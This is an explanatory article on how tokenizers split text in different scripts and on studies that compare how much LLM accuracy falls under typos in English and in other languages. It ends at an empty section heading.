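# Robustness gaps between English and other languages in large language models: the roles of script, diacritics and tokenization

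## How writing is turned into tokens

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Users make mistakes, leave off accents or use their own spellings, which most human readers barely notice but which make the models less accurate. Several studies have found that accuracy falls more in languages other than English, and this difference is the robustness gap.

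Before text reaches a language model, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into units called tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a character or a single byte. A popular explanation for the robustness gap is that tokenizers cut non-Latin scripts and accented letters into too many pieces, which leaves the model more exposed to typos. Judging this explanation requires some knowledge of how text is processed before it reaches the model, starting with how a computer stores a letter.

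### Characters, code points and bytes

Computers store text as numbers, and Unicode is the agreed list that assigns a number to every character. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of the standard, treats characters as abstract units of writing. A lowercase "a" is the same character in every font, but the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" are different characters even though they look alike. A character's number is called its code point. Unicode has room for 1,114,112 code points, which are usually written in base 16 after "U+", so the Latin "a" is U+0061.

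Computers store and send text as bytes. A byte has only 256 possible values, so most code points are too large to fit into one. UTF-8, the encoding that nearly all web pages use, turns each code point into one to four bytes, using more bytes for higher code points. Unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation take one byte. Accented letters such as "é" take two, as do Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew and Arabic letters. Code points from U+0800 to U+FFFF, which include Devanagari (the script of Hindi), Thai and most Chinese characters, take three. Emoji and rarer characters take four.

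| Character | Code point | Bytes in UTF-8 | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | U+0068 | 104 | 1 |
| é | U+00E9 | 195, 169 | 2 |
| س (Arabic s) | U+0633 | 216, 179 | 2 |
| न (Devanagari n) | U+0928 | 224, 164, 168 | 3 |

UTF-8 stores each English letter in a single byte because it is built on ASCII, an older American standard whose 128 codes already covered the English alphabet. UTF-8 keeps those codes unchanged so that older files and programs still work.

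The differences add up over a word. "Hello" has five letters, five code points and five bytes. The Hindi greeting "नमस्ते" (namaste) has 18 bytes, which Rust's *Storing UTF-8 Encoded Text with Strings*, a chapter of that programming language's manual, sets out one by one. They make up six code points, yet a Hindi reader sees four letters, because two of the six are marks that cannot stand alone: one cancels the vowel of the consonant before it, and the other adds the vowel "e". Marks of this kind are diacritics, a term that also covers accents, underdots, tone marks and the vowel signs of Arabic. (Unicode also allows "é" as a plain "e" followed by a separate accent, which makes two code points and three bytes.)

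### Byte-pair encoding

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, each with its own number. The model uses the number to look up a vector, a long row of values adjusted during training, and these vectors are all it receives of the text. *SentencePiece* (Kudo and Richardson, 2018), which describes a tokenizer of the same name, gives an example with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. "Hello world." is split into "He", "ll", "o", "world" and a full stop, and the model receives 151, 88, 21, 887, 6. The number 887 does not indicate that the word contains an "o" or that it is one letter away from "would", so a model can learn spelling only indirectly, from patterns in its training text.

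A vocabulary of whole words is impractical. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) points out that no list can hold every name, misspelling and accented form that people will type. Using single characters avoids that problem but produces many more tokens, and in the usual language model design, part of the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. Most tokenizers therefore use pieces of words.

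The most common way to choose the pieces is byte-pair encoding (BPE). It began in 1994 as a method for compressing data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it so that translation programs could handle words that were not in their training data. BPE first splits every word of a training text into characters. It then counts all adjacent pairs, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and repeats these two steps.

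Their demonstration program runs on a tiny corpus that contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The counts here leave out the end-of-word symbol that the program also adds. The pair "e"+"s" occurs in "newest" and "widest", so its count is 6 + 3 = 9. The pair "s"+"t" also has a count of 9, but "e"+"s" wins the tie because it comes first. The pair "w"+"e" has a count of 8, from "lower" and "newest".

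| Merge | Pair | Count | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | l·o·w, l·o·w·e·r, n·e·w·e·s·t, w·i·d·e·s·t |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l·o·w, l·o·w·e·r, n·e·w·es·t, w·i·d·es·t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | l·o·w, l·o·w·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo·w, lo·w·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low, low·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |

Each merge changes the pair counts for the next. The pair "w"+"e" was a strong candidate because it occurred 8 times, but the first merge used up the second "e" of "newest" and reduced that count to 2. Three further merges would make "newest" a single token, while "widest", which is half as frequent, would still be in four pieces.

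The vocabulary now has 14 entries, the ten letters of the corpus and four merged symbols. A vocabulary's size is the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges, which the designer chooses. Real vocabularies are far larger. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained fourteen otherwise identical models, each with a different existing tokenizer. The tokenizers' vocabularies ranged from 259 entries to more than 256,000.

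The tokenizer splits new text into characters, then applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Lowest" never occurred in the toy corpus, but the four merges turn it into "low" and "est". "Slower" becomes "s", "low", "e" and "r". The number of tokens in a word therefore depends on how often its letter sequences occurred in the tokenizer's training text, which may not resemble the text people later type. Altıntaş and colleagues note that even a misspelling such as "teh" may well have its own token if it was common in the web pages used to train the tokenizer. Most tokenizers also split text at spaces first and never merge across the split, so even a pair as common as "New York" cannot become one token.

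The toy vocabulary has no entry for "é" or "न". Some older tokenizers replace such characters with a single "unknown" token, which loses the original character. The modern solution is to include all 256 possible byte values in the vocabulary, so that any character without its own token can be encoded as its UTF-8 bytes. Petrov and colleagues give the example "I love açaí", where "ç" and "í" become two byte tokens each, so the four letters of "açaí" take six tokens.

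Many tokenizers run BPE entirely on bytes. The starting symbols are the 256 byte values, so "n", which is one byte, is a token from the outset. The Devanagari "न" starts as three symbols and becomes a single token only if it appears often enough in the training text for BPE to learn the two merges that join them.

### Fertility and the tokenization premium

When a tokenizer cuts a word into many tokens, researchers speak of fragmentation, and they have two common ways of measuring it. Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, use fertility, the average number of tokens per word:

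fertility = number of tokens ÷ number of words

The lowest possible value is 1, for a text in which every word has its own token. The tokenization premium compares languages instead, and it needs the same content in both:

premium = tokens in the translation ÷ tokens in the English text

A greeting from Petrov and colleagues illustrates both fertility and premium. The tokenizer that ChatGPT used in 2023 split "Have a great day!" into five tokens, one for each word and one for the exclamation mark. It split the Italian "Vi auguro una buona giornata!" into nine: Vi, aug, uro, una, bu, ona, giorn, ata and the exclamation mark. Without punctuation, the fertility is 4 ÷ 4 = 1 token per word in English and 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 in Italian. The premium for the whole Italian sentence is 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8, which is higher than the ratio of the fertilities mainly because the Italian sentence has one more word.

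A single greeting is too small a sample, so studies count the tokens in thousands of translated sentences and divide each language's total by the English total to get its premium. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) found premiums for French of 1.31 to 1.58 across seven tokenizers in current use.

Fertility is the weaker measure for comparing languages. It depends on what counts as a word, and Chinese is written without spaces between words. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) reports that Chinese had the highest fertility of the languages it studied, and attributes this partly to the missing word boundaries. But Serval, comparing translations of the same news, found that Chinese needed fewer tokens than French on six of the seven tokenizers. Fertility is also an average, so it doesn't show how unevenly words are split. A fertility of 1.5 may mean that the tokenizer cuts every other word in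 two, or that it leaves nine words in ten whole and cuts the tenth into six.

### Perturbations, drops and the gap

Fertility and premium describe only the tokenizer. To see how a model's answers are affected, researchers make small changes to the text of a test and run it again. Such a change is called a perturbation if a human reader can still recover the meaning. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) generates perturbations with a program that imitates typing errors. The program picks a word and replaces, inserts, deletes or transposes characters, using the language's keyboard layout so that a replacement comes from a neighbouring key. It places errors more often in the middle or at the end of a word, as human typists do. Altıntaş and colleagues instead had native speakers write the changes by hand, including Turkish typed on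 an English keyboard, where "ş" becomes "s".

The loss of accuracy can then go into the record in two ways:

absolute drop = clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy

relative drop = absolute drop ÷ clean accuracy

The absolute drop is in percentage points and gives the number of extra wrong answers per hundred questions. The relative drop, which Altıntaş and colleagues use, gives the share of the original accuracy that has gone. The robustness gap is the drop in the other language minus the drop in English, under comparable perturbation, and it can come out positive on one measure and negative on the other. Take these invented results:

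| | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 72% | 18 points | 20% |
| Other language | 50% | 35% | 15 points | 30% |

The other language is more robust by the absolute measure, with a gap of −3 points, but less robust by the relative measure, with a gap of +10 points. Both figures are correct, so a claim that a model is "less robust" in some language means little unless the reader knows whether the drop is absolute or relative and how high the clean accuracy was.

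It is hard to perturb text comparably across languages. Changing one character per word affects only a small part of a long Turkish word but may affect half of a Chinese one. In Hindi, it also matters whether the program counts code points or letters as a reader sees them, since deleting one code point from "नमस्ते" may remove a whole consonant or only a vowel sign.

Multiple-choice tests add another distortion because a model can score by guessing. With four options, guessing earns about 25%, and accuracy has little room to fall below that. If a model can answer 80% of the questions in English and guesses at the rest, its accuracy is 80 + 20 ÷ 4 = 85%. If it can answer only 20% in another language, its accuracy there is 20 + 80 ÷ 4 = 40%. If typos then halve the share it can answer in each language, accuracy falls to 40 + 60 ÷ 4 = 55% in English and 10 + 90 ÷ 4 = 32.5% in the other language.

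Although the damage was the same, the English score drops by 30 points (about 35%) and the other language's by 7.5 points (about 19%), so English looks more fragile on both measures. Subtracting the 25% floor from every score before calculating the relative drop gives a loss of one half in each language. Since models generally do worse in languages their developers did not target, this floor will more often hide a robustness gap than create one.

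Altıntaş and colleagues guarded against the problem by choosing easy questions, such as the capital of France, each of which more than 70% of their models answered correctly before any perturbation. This left plenty of room for accuracy to fall, but it limited the test to simple facts and sums.

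## Do models lose more accuracy outside English?

Two studies have compared how well models handle typing or spelling errors in English and several other languages, and their results conflict. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* tested open models from 2024 and 2025 on simulated typing errors and concluded that English is among the most robust languages. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025) tested older models on real spelling mistakes from Wikipedia and found English the least robust. Both conclusions depend heavily on how many words the researchers corrupted and how they calculated the drop in performance.

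### Simulated typing errors in twelve languages

The keyboard-based program behind the simulated errors is called MulTypo. Given a text and a typo rate, it works as follows:

1. It multiplies the number of words by the typo rate and rounds the result. At a rate of 10%, a 20-word question gets two typos.
2. It picks a word at random, with a chance proportional to the square root of the word's length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to be picked as a four-letter one. It skips numbers and number words, because changing them could change the answer.
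3. It picks a position in the word. The first letter never changes. The second has a weight of 0.1 and the last a weight of 0.2, and the weights rise evenly in between.
4. It picks the kind of error. Replacement, deletion and transposition each have a 28.25% chance, and insertion has 15.25%. A wrong letter comes from the key directly to the left or right, and two letters change places only if different hands type them.
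5. It halves the word's chance of being picked again and starts over, until it has placed all the typos.

To test whether MulTypo's typos looked human, the researchers showed at least 15 people per language 30 sentences with typos, half made by MulTypo and half by a simpler program that ignores the keyboard layout. In English, people judged an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, against 4.8 of the others. In Arabic the averages were 6.0 and 6.6, so the Arabic results below used typos that readers found no more natural than random ones.

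The researchers then tested 18 open models, which anyone can download. They used three sizes each of Gemma (from Google), Qwen (from Alibaba) and OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI, which trained it mainly on English), with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each size came in a base version, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, which has had further training in following instructions. There were five kinds of test:

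- XNLI: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither
- Belebele: multiple-choice questions about a short passage
- MMMLU: multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects
- MGSM: school maths problems in words
- FLORES-200: translation into and out of English

The next table gives the drop in points at a typo rate of 10%, with the relative drop in brackets. Each figure is an average over the tests available in that language. A minus sign means the score went up.

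| | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −1.1 (−2.0%) | 3.5 (5.6%) | 1.7 (3.0%) |
| German | 0.8 (1.5%) | 2.1 (4.0%) | 2.6 (6.4%) |
| French | 1.5 (2.8%) | 1.8 (3.3%) | 2.9 (6.3%) |
| Greek | −0.1 (−0.2%) | 3.1 (6.5%) | 2.0 (5.1%) |
| Russian | 6.8 (11.9%) | 2.6 (4.7%) | 6.6 (15.8%) |
| Arabic | 5.0 (9.7%) | 2.6 (5.5%) | 2.1 (6.9%) |
| Hindi | 4.3 (9.4%) | 4.1 (10.0%) | 2.3 (8.6%) |
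| Bengali | 5.0 (10.6%) | 6.7 (17.5%) | 1.2 (5.9%) |

Gemma's results largely match the popular account, with small losses in German and French and large ones in Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Bengali. Its English score rose by 1.1 points. Typos do not make questions easier, so this rise shows roughly how far these averages can move by chance, and differences of about a point between languages mean little.

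The researchers write that English "consistently exhibits the highest robustness" across the three families. In relative terms, this is true of Gemma and OLMo but not Qwen. Qwen lost 5.6% in English, more than in French, German, Russian or Arabic, which puts English fifth out of eight languages.

Script does not reliably predict the losses either. Greek and Russian both use non-Latin alphabets with two-byte letters, yet Gemma lost no accuracy in Greek and 6.8 points in Russian. The researchers suggest that robustness depends on both plenty of training text and a familiar script. Russian has plenty of text, so by their explanation its script would have to be the cause, but then Greek should have lost accuracy too.

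Some of the contrast may arise because the languages were not all given the same tests. Typos lowered accuracy a lot on MGSM but little on XNLI. The lack of MGSM questions in Greek therefore makes models look more robust in that language, while the lack of XNLI questions in Bengali makes them look less robust. Russian had no MMMLU questions, which may be why Gemma's clean average is higher in Russian (57.3) than in English (56.4).

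The Bengali comparison can be roughly corrected by assuming that the five tests count equally and that typos don't lower Qwen's accuracy on English XNLI. Its average English loss on the other four tests would then be 3.5 × 5 ÷ 4, or about 4.4 points, still well below the 6.7 points it lost in Bengali.

Only English, German, French, Arabic and Hindi had all five tests. Of these, Hindi is the only language in which every model family lost more accuracy than it did in English on both measures, though the absolute difference was only 0.6 points each for Qwen and OLMo.

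In translation tests, the typos are in English when a model translates out of English and in the other language when it translates into English. All three model families handled the English typos better. For Qwen and OLMo, the difference was clearest in less common languages such as Armenian and Georgian. This suggests that models are less robust outside English, but they also usually score higher when they translate into English, so those scores can drop further.

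A harder maths test produced similar results. The researchers gave three Qwen models the same 60 problems in each of five languages, taken from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, a competition for American high-school students. English, German and French scores held up fairly well under heavy noise, while Russian and especially Bengali scores fell further. Each problem is worth 1.7 points, so a few answers can make a visible difference. The poor Russian result is also odd, since Qwen lost less in Russian than in English on the main tests.

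Larger models were more robust in two of the three families. At a typo rate of 10%, the relative drop fell from 9.9% in the smallest Gemma models to 3.7% in the largest, and from 9.5% to 4.3% in OLMo. In Qwen, it was 5.7% for both the smallest and largest models and 8.2% for those in between. Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but did not make the models more robust, and the tuned versions often lost at least as many points as the base versions. On MGSM, for example, the tuned Gemma models fell from about 48 to 33 when 40% of the words had typos. These figures are averages over languages, so they do not show whether size or tuning changes the gap between English and other languages.

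### Real mistakes from Wikipedia

To collect errors that people had actually made, Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues searched the edit history of 320,000 Wikipedia pages for words that an editor had replaced with a word one character different. Their dataset, WikiTypo, pairs correct words with their misspellings. It has between 3,300 entries (Hindi) and 15,000 (German) per language, and also covers English, Spanish, French and Turkish.

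The researchers fine-tuned nine models, giving each further training on the task in all the languages at once. The oldest was Google's mBERT, from 2018, with 179 million parameters, and the largest was Google's mT5-13B, with 13 billion. They then replaced words in the test sentences with misspellings from the collection, aiming for one word in five, up to four per example.

For most of the models, accuracy fell furthest in English. On XNLI, mBERT lost 10.61 points in English and 2.97 in Hindi. But the English test also had more errors, with 14% of words misspelled on XNLI compared with 9% in Hindi. Other languages had fewer errors because the limit of four misspelled words covers a smaller share of the text in languages that need more words for the same sentence, and because words missing from the collection of misspellings cannot be swapped.

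A simple correction is to divide each drop by the share of words that contained errors. The table shows the result as points lost for every 10% of words corrupted.

| XNLI | Words corrupted | mBERT: drop | mBERT: drop per 10% | mT5-13B: drop | mT5-13B: drop per 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14% | 10.61 | 7.6 | 5.25 | 3.8 |
| Spanish | 11% | 8.06 | 7.3 | 4.21 | 3.8 |
| French | 11% | 6.72 | 6.1 | 3.86 | 3.5 |
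| German | 13% | 5.73 | 4.4 | 4.36 | 3.4 |
| Turkish | 15% | 4.73 | 3.2 | 3.41 | 2.3 |
| Hindi | 9% | 2.97 | 3.3 | 5.11 | 5.7 |

After the correction, English still had the largest loss in mBERT, though only slightly larger than Spanish. In mT5-13B, the largest model, Hindi clearly had the largest loss. The models in between suggest that this reversal is not an accident of one model, since the English disadvantage shrank as models grew. The corrected English loss was 1.3 times the Hindi loss in the 580-million-parameter mT5, about 1.1 times in the versions with one and three billion parameters, and equal to it in BLOOM, a seven-billion-parameter model from another developer.

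The correction assumes that every error is equally harmful, which is unlikely. The researchers point out that the English errors fell on more important words. The English test had 4,475 misspelled verbs, compared with 2,200 to 2,600 in Spanish, German and French. It also had more misspelled nouns. Together, misspelled nouns and verbs made up about 6.7% of all words in the English test, 4.0% in French, 3.8% in Spanish and 3.3% in German.

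Dividing the drops by these shares instead makes English the most robust of the four languages for both models. For every 1% of the text that consisted of misspelled nouns and verbs, mBERT lost 1.6 points in English, 1.7 in French, 1.8 in German and 2.1 in Spanish. This calculation is also crude, because a misspelled "not" can do as much harm as a misspelled verb, but it shows that the poor English result may reflect which words happened to be in the collection. The researchers had no comparable word counts for Hindi or Turkish.

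The two other WikiTypo tests give little evidence that English is especially vulnerable. In SNIPS, the model sorts short requests, such as asking to hear an album, into seven types. Four of the five mT5 models lost more accuracy in Hindi than in English, even though a smaller share of the Hindi words had errors. But the losses were all below two points, and the widest gap was 13 requests out of 1,400. The remaining test, in which models pick out names, had no noisy Hindi version. It used simulated typos because Wikipedia's editors had left few misspelled names to collect.

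Whether the errors come from Wikipedia or are simulated also seems to matter too little to explain the disagreement between the studies. The MulTypo study tested both kinds of error on one Gemma model in English, German, French and Hindi. With errors in 10% of words, the two kinds gave scores within four points of each other on four of the five tests. On the fifth, MMMLU, the score was 5.6 points lower with Wikipedia errors. A large difference appeared only at much higher error rates. With errors in 70% of words, the model scored 16.4 on MGSM with Wikipedia errors and 38.8 with simulated ones. This may be partly because some of the Wikipedia "errors" are different words with a different meaning.

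### How the choice of measure changes the answer

The rows below compare the English and Hindi XNLI results in several ways, using the same answers from the same models. The third row corrects the relative drop for guessing, which would get about 33.3% right because XNLI has three possible answers.

| XNLI | mBERT: English | mBERT: Hindi | mT5-13B: English | mT5-13B: Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
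| Absolute drop | 10.61 points | 2.97 points | 5.25 points | 5.11 points |
| Relative drop | 12.9% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| Relative drop above guessing | 21.6% | 8.1% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Absolute drop per 10% of words corrupted | 7.6 points | 3.3 points | 3.8 points | 5.7 points |

All four measures lead to the same conclusion about mBERT. For mT5-13B, English does worse on the absolute drop, the measure Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues used, but Hindi does worse on the other three. The differences in the first three rows are small. The amount of noise, which the headline drops don't show, makes the biggest difference.

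The MulTypo results contain a similar reversal. OLMo lost more points in English (1.7) than in Bengali (1.2), but it lost a larger share of its clean score in Bengali (5.9%) than in English (3.0%). Neither comparison is good evidence about robustness, because OLMo's clean average in Bengali was only 20.3 and two of the four Bengali tests were multiple-choice, so much of that score could be guesswork.

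Averages can also mislead when they cover different tests for each language. On WikiTypo, mT5-13B loses an average of 2.91 points in Hindi and 2.82 in English, but the English average includes the test with names, which had no Hindi version. On the two tests that both languages had, the average drop in English is 2.92 points, almost the same as in Hindi.

An error rate that is realistic in one language can be unrealistic in another, so setting the same rate in every language does not fully solve the problem of noise. In *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings*, Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues (2022) ran an earlier test with Wikipedia errors. They asked language experts to judge whether questions about flights were realistic for a user who was in a hurry, careless or not a native speaker. The highest error rate the experts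 found realistic was 5% in Hindi, 10% in French and Spanish, and 20% in German.

For XNLI, Stickland and colleagues chose an error rate of 5% in every language because higher rates put an implausible number of errors in long sentences and sometimes changed the correct answer. The WikiTypo version of XNLI has errors in 9% to 15% of its words. Some of the measured accuracy loss may therefore come from questions where the errors changed a sentence's meaning and the model gave a reasonable answer to the altered sentence.

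*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) also reports that deliberate changes to the text sometimes reduce accuracy by a larger percentage in English than in other languages. Most of the loss came from replacing words, while changing characters had little effect, so the finding has limited relevance to typos.

The two main studies have fairly similar findings after accounting for the noise and the measures. Neither gives good evidence that English is especially fragile in the larger models. Both suggest larger losses in Hindi than in English, and the MulTypo results suggest the same for Bengali, at least for Gemma and Qwen. For German and French, the differences from English are small and go in both directions.

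### Korean, Japanese and French

MulTypo covers languages that people type letter by letter, so it leaves out scripts such as Chinese. Researchers have tested some of the missing languages separately, and their results show how much a single error can differ between writing systems.

Most people type Japanese by entering the sounds in Latin letters, which a program then converts into Japanese characters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) gives the example of "sanka", which becomes 参加, "participation". Typing the last two letters in the wrong order gives "sanak", which becomes 三亜k, a nonsense string that shares no characters with the intended word. An English reader would still recognise "participatoin", which contains the same kind of slip.

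Eleven open models answered 384 multiple-choice questions. Typing keys in the wrong order lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on average, and typing wrong keys lowered it by 6.7. When the typing was correct but the program chose another word with the same sound, accuracy hardly fell.

Korean letters, called jamo, are grouped into blocks that each stand for a syllable. A wrong key can turn a block into a different valid syllable or break it into loose letters. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) introduced such errors into 35,030 exam questions. With errors in a quarter of the syllables, accuracy fell by up to 10.0 points for the Korean-English model EXAONE-7.8B and up to 7.0 for a small Qwen model. Deleting the spaces between words had almost no effect. Swapping letters reduced accuracy more for the larger of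 two EXAONE models than for the smaller one.

French losses were much smaller. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six Qwen and Gemma models on French text with typos, missing accents or missing apostrophes. Even at the higher of two noise levels, which affected 5% to 10% of the words, the models lost only 0.6 to 1.8 points. French losses were also modest in the MulTypo results.

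These figures show that typos lower accuracy in each language, but not that Japanese and Korean are more fragile than French, because the tests used different questions and different amounts of noise. None of the tests included the same questions in English, so they also can't show a robustness gap between English and the other languages.

### Commercial models

Most of the models discussed so far are small enough to run on a few processors, while most people use much larger commercial models. The commercial models are also sensitive to typos, at least in English. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, made small changes to the questions in well-known tests and compared two commercial models with six open ones.

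On six multiple-choice tests, typos lowered the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.6% to 74.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, fell from 74.0% to 64.7%. The open models lost between 7.1 and 9.3 points, so Claude lost less than any of them and GPT-5 lost about as much as the worst. By default, each word had a 50% chance of receiving a typo.

Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from the wording of the questions. They distinguish questions that a model always gets right or wrong from questions where its success depends on the version it sees. In mathematical terms, they split the total variance into two parts:

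total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Suppose a model answers two questions in four versions each, scoring 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. It gets all four versions of the first question right and two versions of the second. Its overall accuracy is 0.75, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The accuracies for the two questions are 1 and 0.5, so the variance between questions is 0.0625. The variance within questions is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second, an average of 0.125. Changes in wording therefore account for 0.125 / 0.1875, or two thirds, of the total variance.

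This share was about half in most of the open models and lower, but still above a quarter, in the commercial models. The changes included paraphrases, extra spaces and added quotation marks as well as typos, so the figure describes sensitivity to small changes in general. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, so a model that leads on clean text may not be the best choice for people who make mistakes.

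Letting a model reason before it answers does not reliably solve the problem. For Claude Opus 4.5, step-by-step reasoning reduced the average drop in accuracy under three kinds of word-level change from 2.79 to 2.38 points. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for the newer GPT-5.4 when they replaced one character in 10% of the words with one from a neighbouring key. Average accuracy across four English tests fell from 90.8% to 81.5% without extended reasoning, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it.

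There is very little evidence on how the strongest current models behave in languages other than English. Lee and Lee report that Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite followed the same pattern as the smaller models on Korean typos, but they did not test it in English. Zhu and colleagues found a 30-point drop under keyboard noise on CMath, a Chinese maths test, but did not test an English version. None of these studies tests a commercial model from 2026 on the same questions, with comparable typos, in English and another language, so the size of the robustness gap in the strongest current models is unknown.

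## Why some scripts and accented letters need more tokens

Many tokenizers split Hindi and Bengali, the languages with the strongest evidence of a robustness gap, into far more tokens than English. The finding in its present form dates to two 2023 studies, which were mainly about the price of using models and did not test typos. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) ran translations of the same sentences through ChatGPT's tokenizer. Languages with their own script, such as Telugu and Georgian, needed up to five times as many tokens as languages in Latin letters. Petrov and colleagues compared 17 tokenizers on about 200 languages. With the tokenizer shared by ChatGPT and GPT-4, the highest ratio was for Shan, a language of Myanmar, which needed 15 times as many tokens as English.

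Three things raise the count: characters that take several bytes, a vocabulary with few merges for the language, and long words with many endings.

### More bytes per character

The first sentence of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights shows how the bytes add up. The table counts every code point as a character, including spaces and marks encoded separately from their letters.

| | Sentence | Characters | Bytes |
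|---|---|---|---|
| English | All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights. | 63 | 63 |
| Hindi | सभी मनुष्यों को गौरव और अधिकारों के मामले में जन्मजात स्वतन्त्रता और समानता प्राप्त है। | 87 | 233 |
| Yoruba | Gbogbo ènìyàn ni a bí ní òmìnira; iyì àti ẹ̀tọ́ kọ̀ọ̀kan sì dọ́gba. | 67 | 92 |

In the Hindi sentence, every code point except the 14 spaces takes three bytes. Yoruba, which is spoken mainly in Nigeria, uses Latin letters with underdots and tone marks. Its plain letters take one byte each, but "ẹ̀" takes five: three for the "e" with its underdot and two for the tone mark, because Unicode has no single code point for the combination.

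A tokenizer that starts from bytes and has learned no merges would need 63, 233 and 92 tokens for these sentences. Real tokenizers need far fewer, but the reduction differs between languages. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, counted the tokens in 27 articles of the declaration, including the one that opens with this sentence. With GPT-4's tokenizer, from 2023, Hindi needed 5.41 times as many tokens as English, and Yoruba 4.63 times as many. With GPT-4o's, from 2024, the ratios fell to 1.53 for Hindi and 3.14 for Yoruba. The bytes were the same both times, so the improvement must come from the tokenizer. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Yoruba needs about twice as many tokens as Hindi, even though its text has far fewer bytes.

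Petrov and colleagues also counted characters and bytes, which makes it possible to split a premium into three factors, each a ratio to English:

premium = characters × bytes per character × tokens per byte

The next table does this for GPT-4's tokenizer. The text is FLORES-200, a collection of about 2,000 sentences with professional translations.

| | Characters | Bytes per character | Tokens per byte | Premium |
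|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1.00 | 2.55 | 1.88 | 4.79 |
| Odia | 1.03 | 2.65 | 4.57 | 12.48 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 0.34 | 2.74 | 2.05 | 1.91 |
| Russian | 1.09 | 1.82 | 1.26 | 2.49 |
| Yoruba | 0.97 | 1.32 | 2.31 | 2.96 |
| Swahili | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.86 | 1.95 |
| Finnish | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.79 | 1.99 |

Hindi and Odia, another Indian language with its own script, use almost the same number of characters and bytes per character. Nearly all of the difference between Hindi's 4.79 and Odia's 12.48 therefore comes from the third factor, the number of tokens per byte. Chinese characters take three bytes each, but a Chinese sentence has only a third as many characters as its English translation, so both are about the same length in bytes.

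### Too few merges

The number of tokens per byte depends on the tokenizer's merges. If most of the tokenizer's training text is English, most of the merges will build English words. Hindi has a further disadvantage because some of its merges are needed just to assemble single letters. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) likewise attributes the high token counts that tokenizers trained only on English produce in other languages to poor vocabulary coverage, which leaves text close to raw bytes.

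The number of tokens depends on the exact sequence of characters, sometimes with odd results. GPT-2 (2019) had a single token for ゼウス, the Japanese name of the god Zeus, but needed three for 言, the much more common character for "to say". Petrov and colleagues also tested a tokenizer made for German. It split "Als warte er auf etwas." ("Like he's waiting for something") into six tokens, but needed 11 for the same sentence in the dialect of Bern. Over a larger sample, Bernese German needed 1.59 times as many tokens as standard German, while English, measured on different text, needed only 1.35 times as many. Petrov and colleagues suggest that English does well even in tokenizers made for other languages because documents in those languages contain so much English.

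With enough merges, a tokenizer can encode almost any script in few tokens. MuRIL, a model for English and 16 Indian languages, had a premium (the number of tokens relative to English for the same text) of 1.06 for Tamil, compared with 15.58 for GPT-2. MuRIL's premiums for Hindi and Odia were 1.16 and 1.21.

A larger vocabulary does not necessarily reduce the number of tokens a language needs, because how the entries are divided among languages and scripts matters more. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) measured nine tokenizers on 25 combinations of Indian language and script. For Bengali, DeepSeek-V3 had a premium (the ratio of tokens needed to those for the same text in English) of 2.03 with about 129,000 vocabulary entries, while Qwen2.5 had a premium of 5.04 with about 152,000. Sarvam-1, from an Indian developer, reached 1.11 with only 68,000. But its vocabulary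 also has gaps, with premiums of 7.41 for Urdu, written in Arabic script, and 11.78 for Santali, written in Ol Chiki. Sarvam-1 also needs 17% more tokens than GPT-4o for the same English text, which makes its premiums look slightly better than they should.

### When a token holds only part of a character

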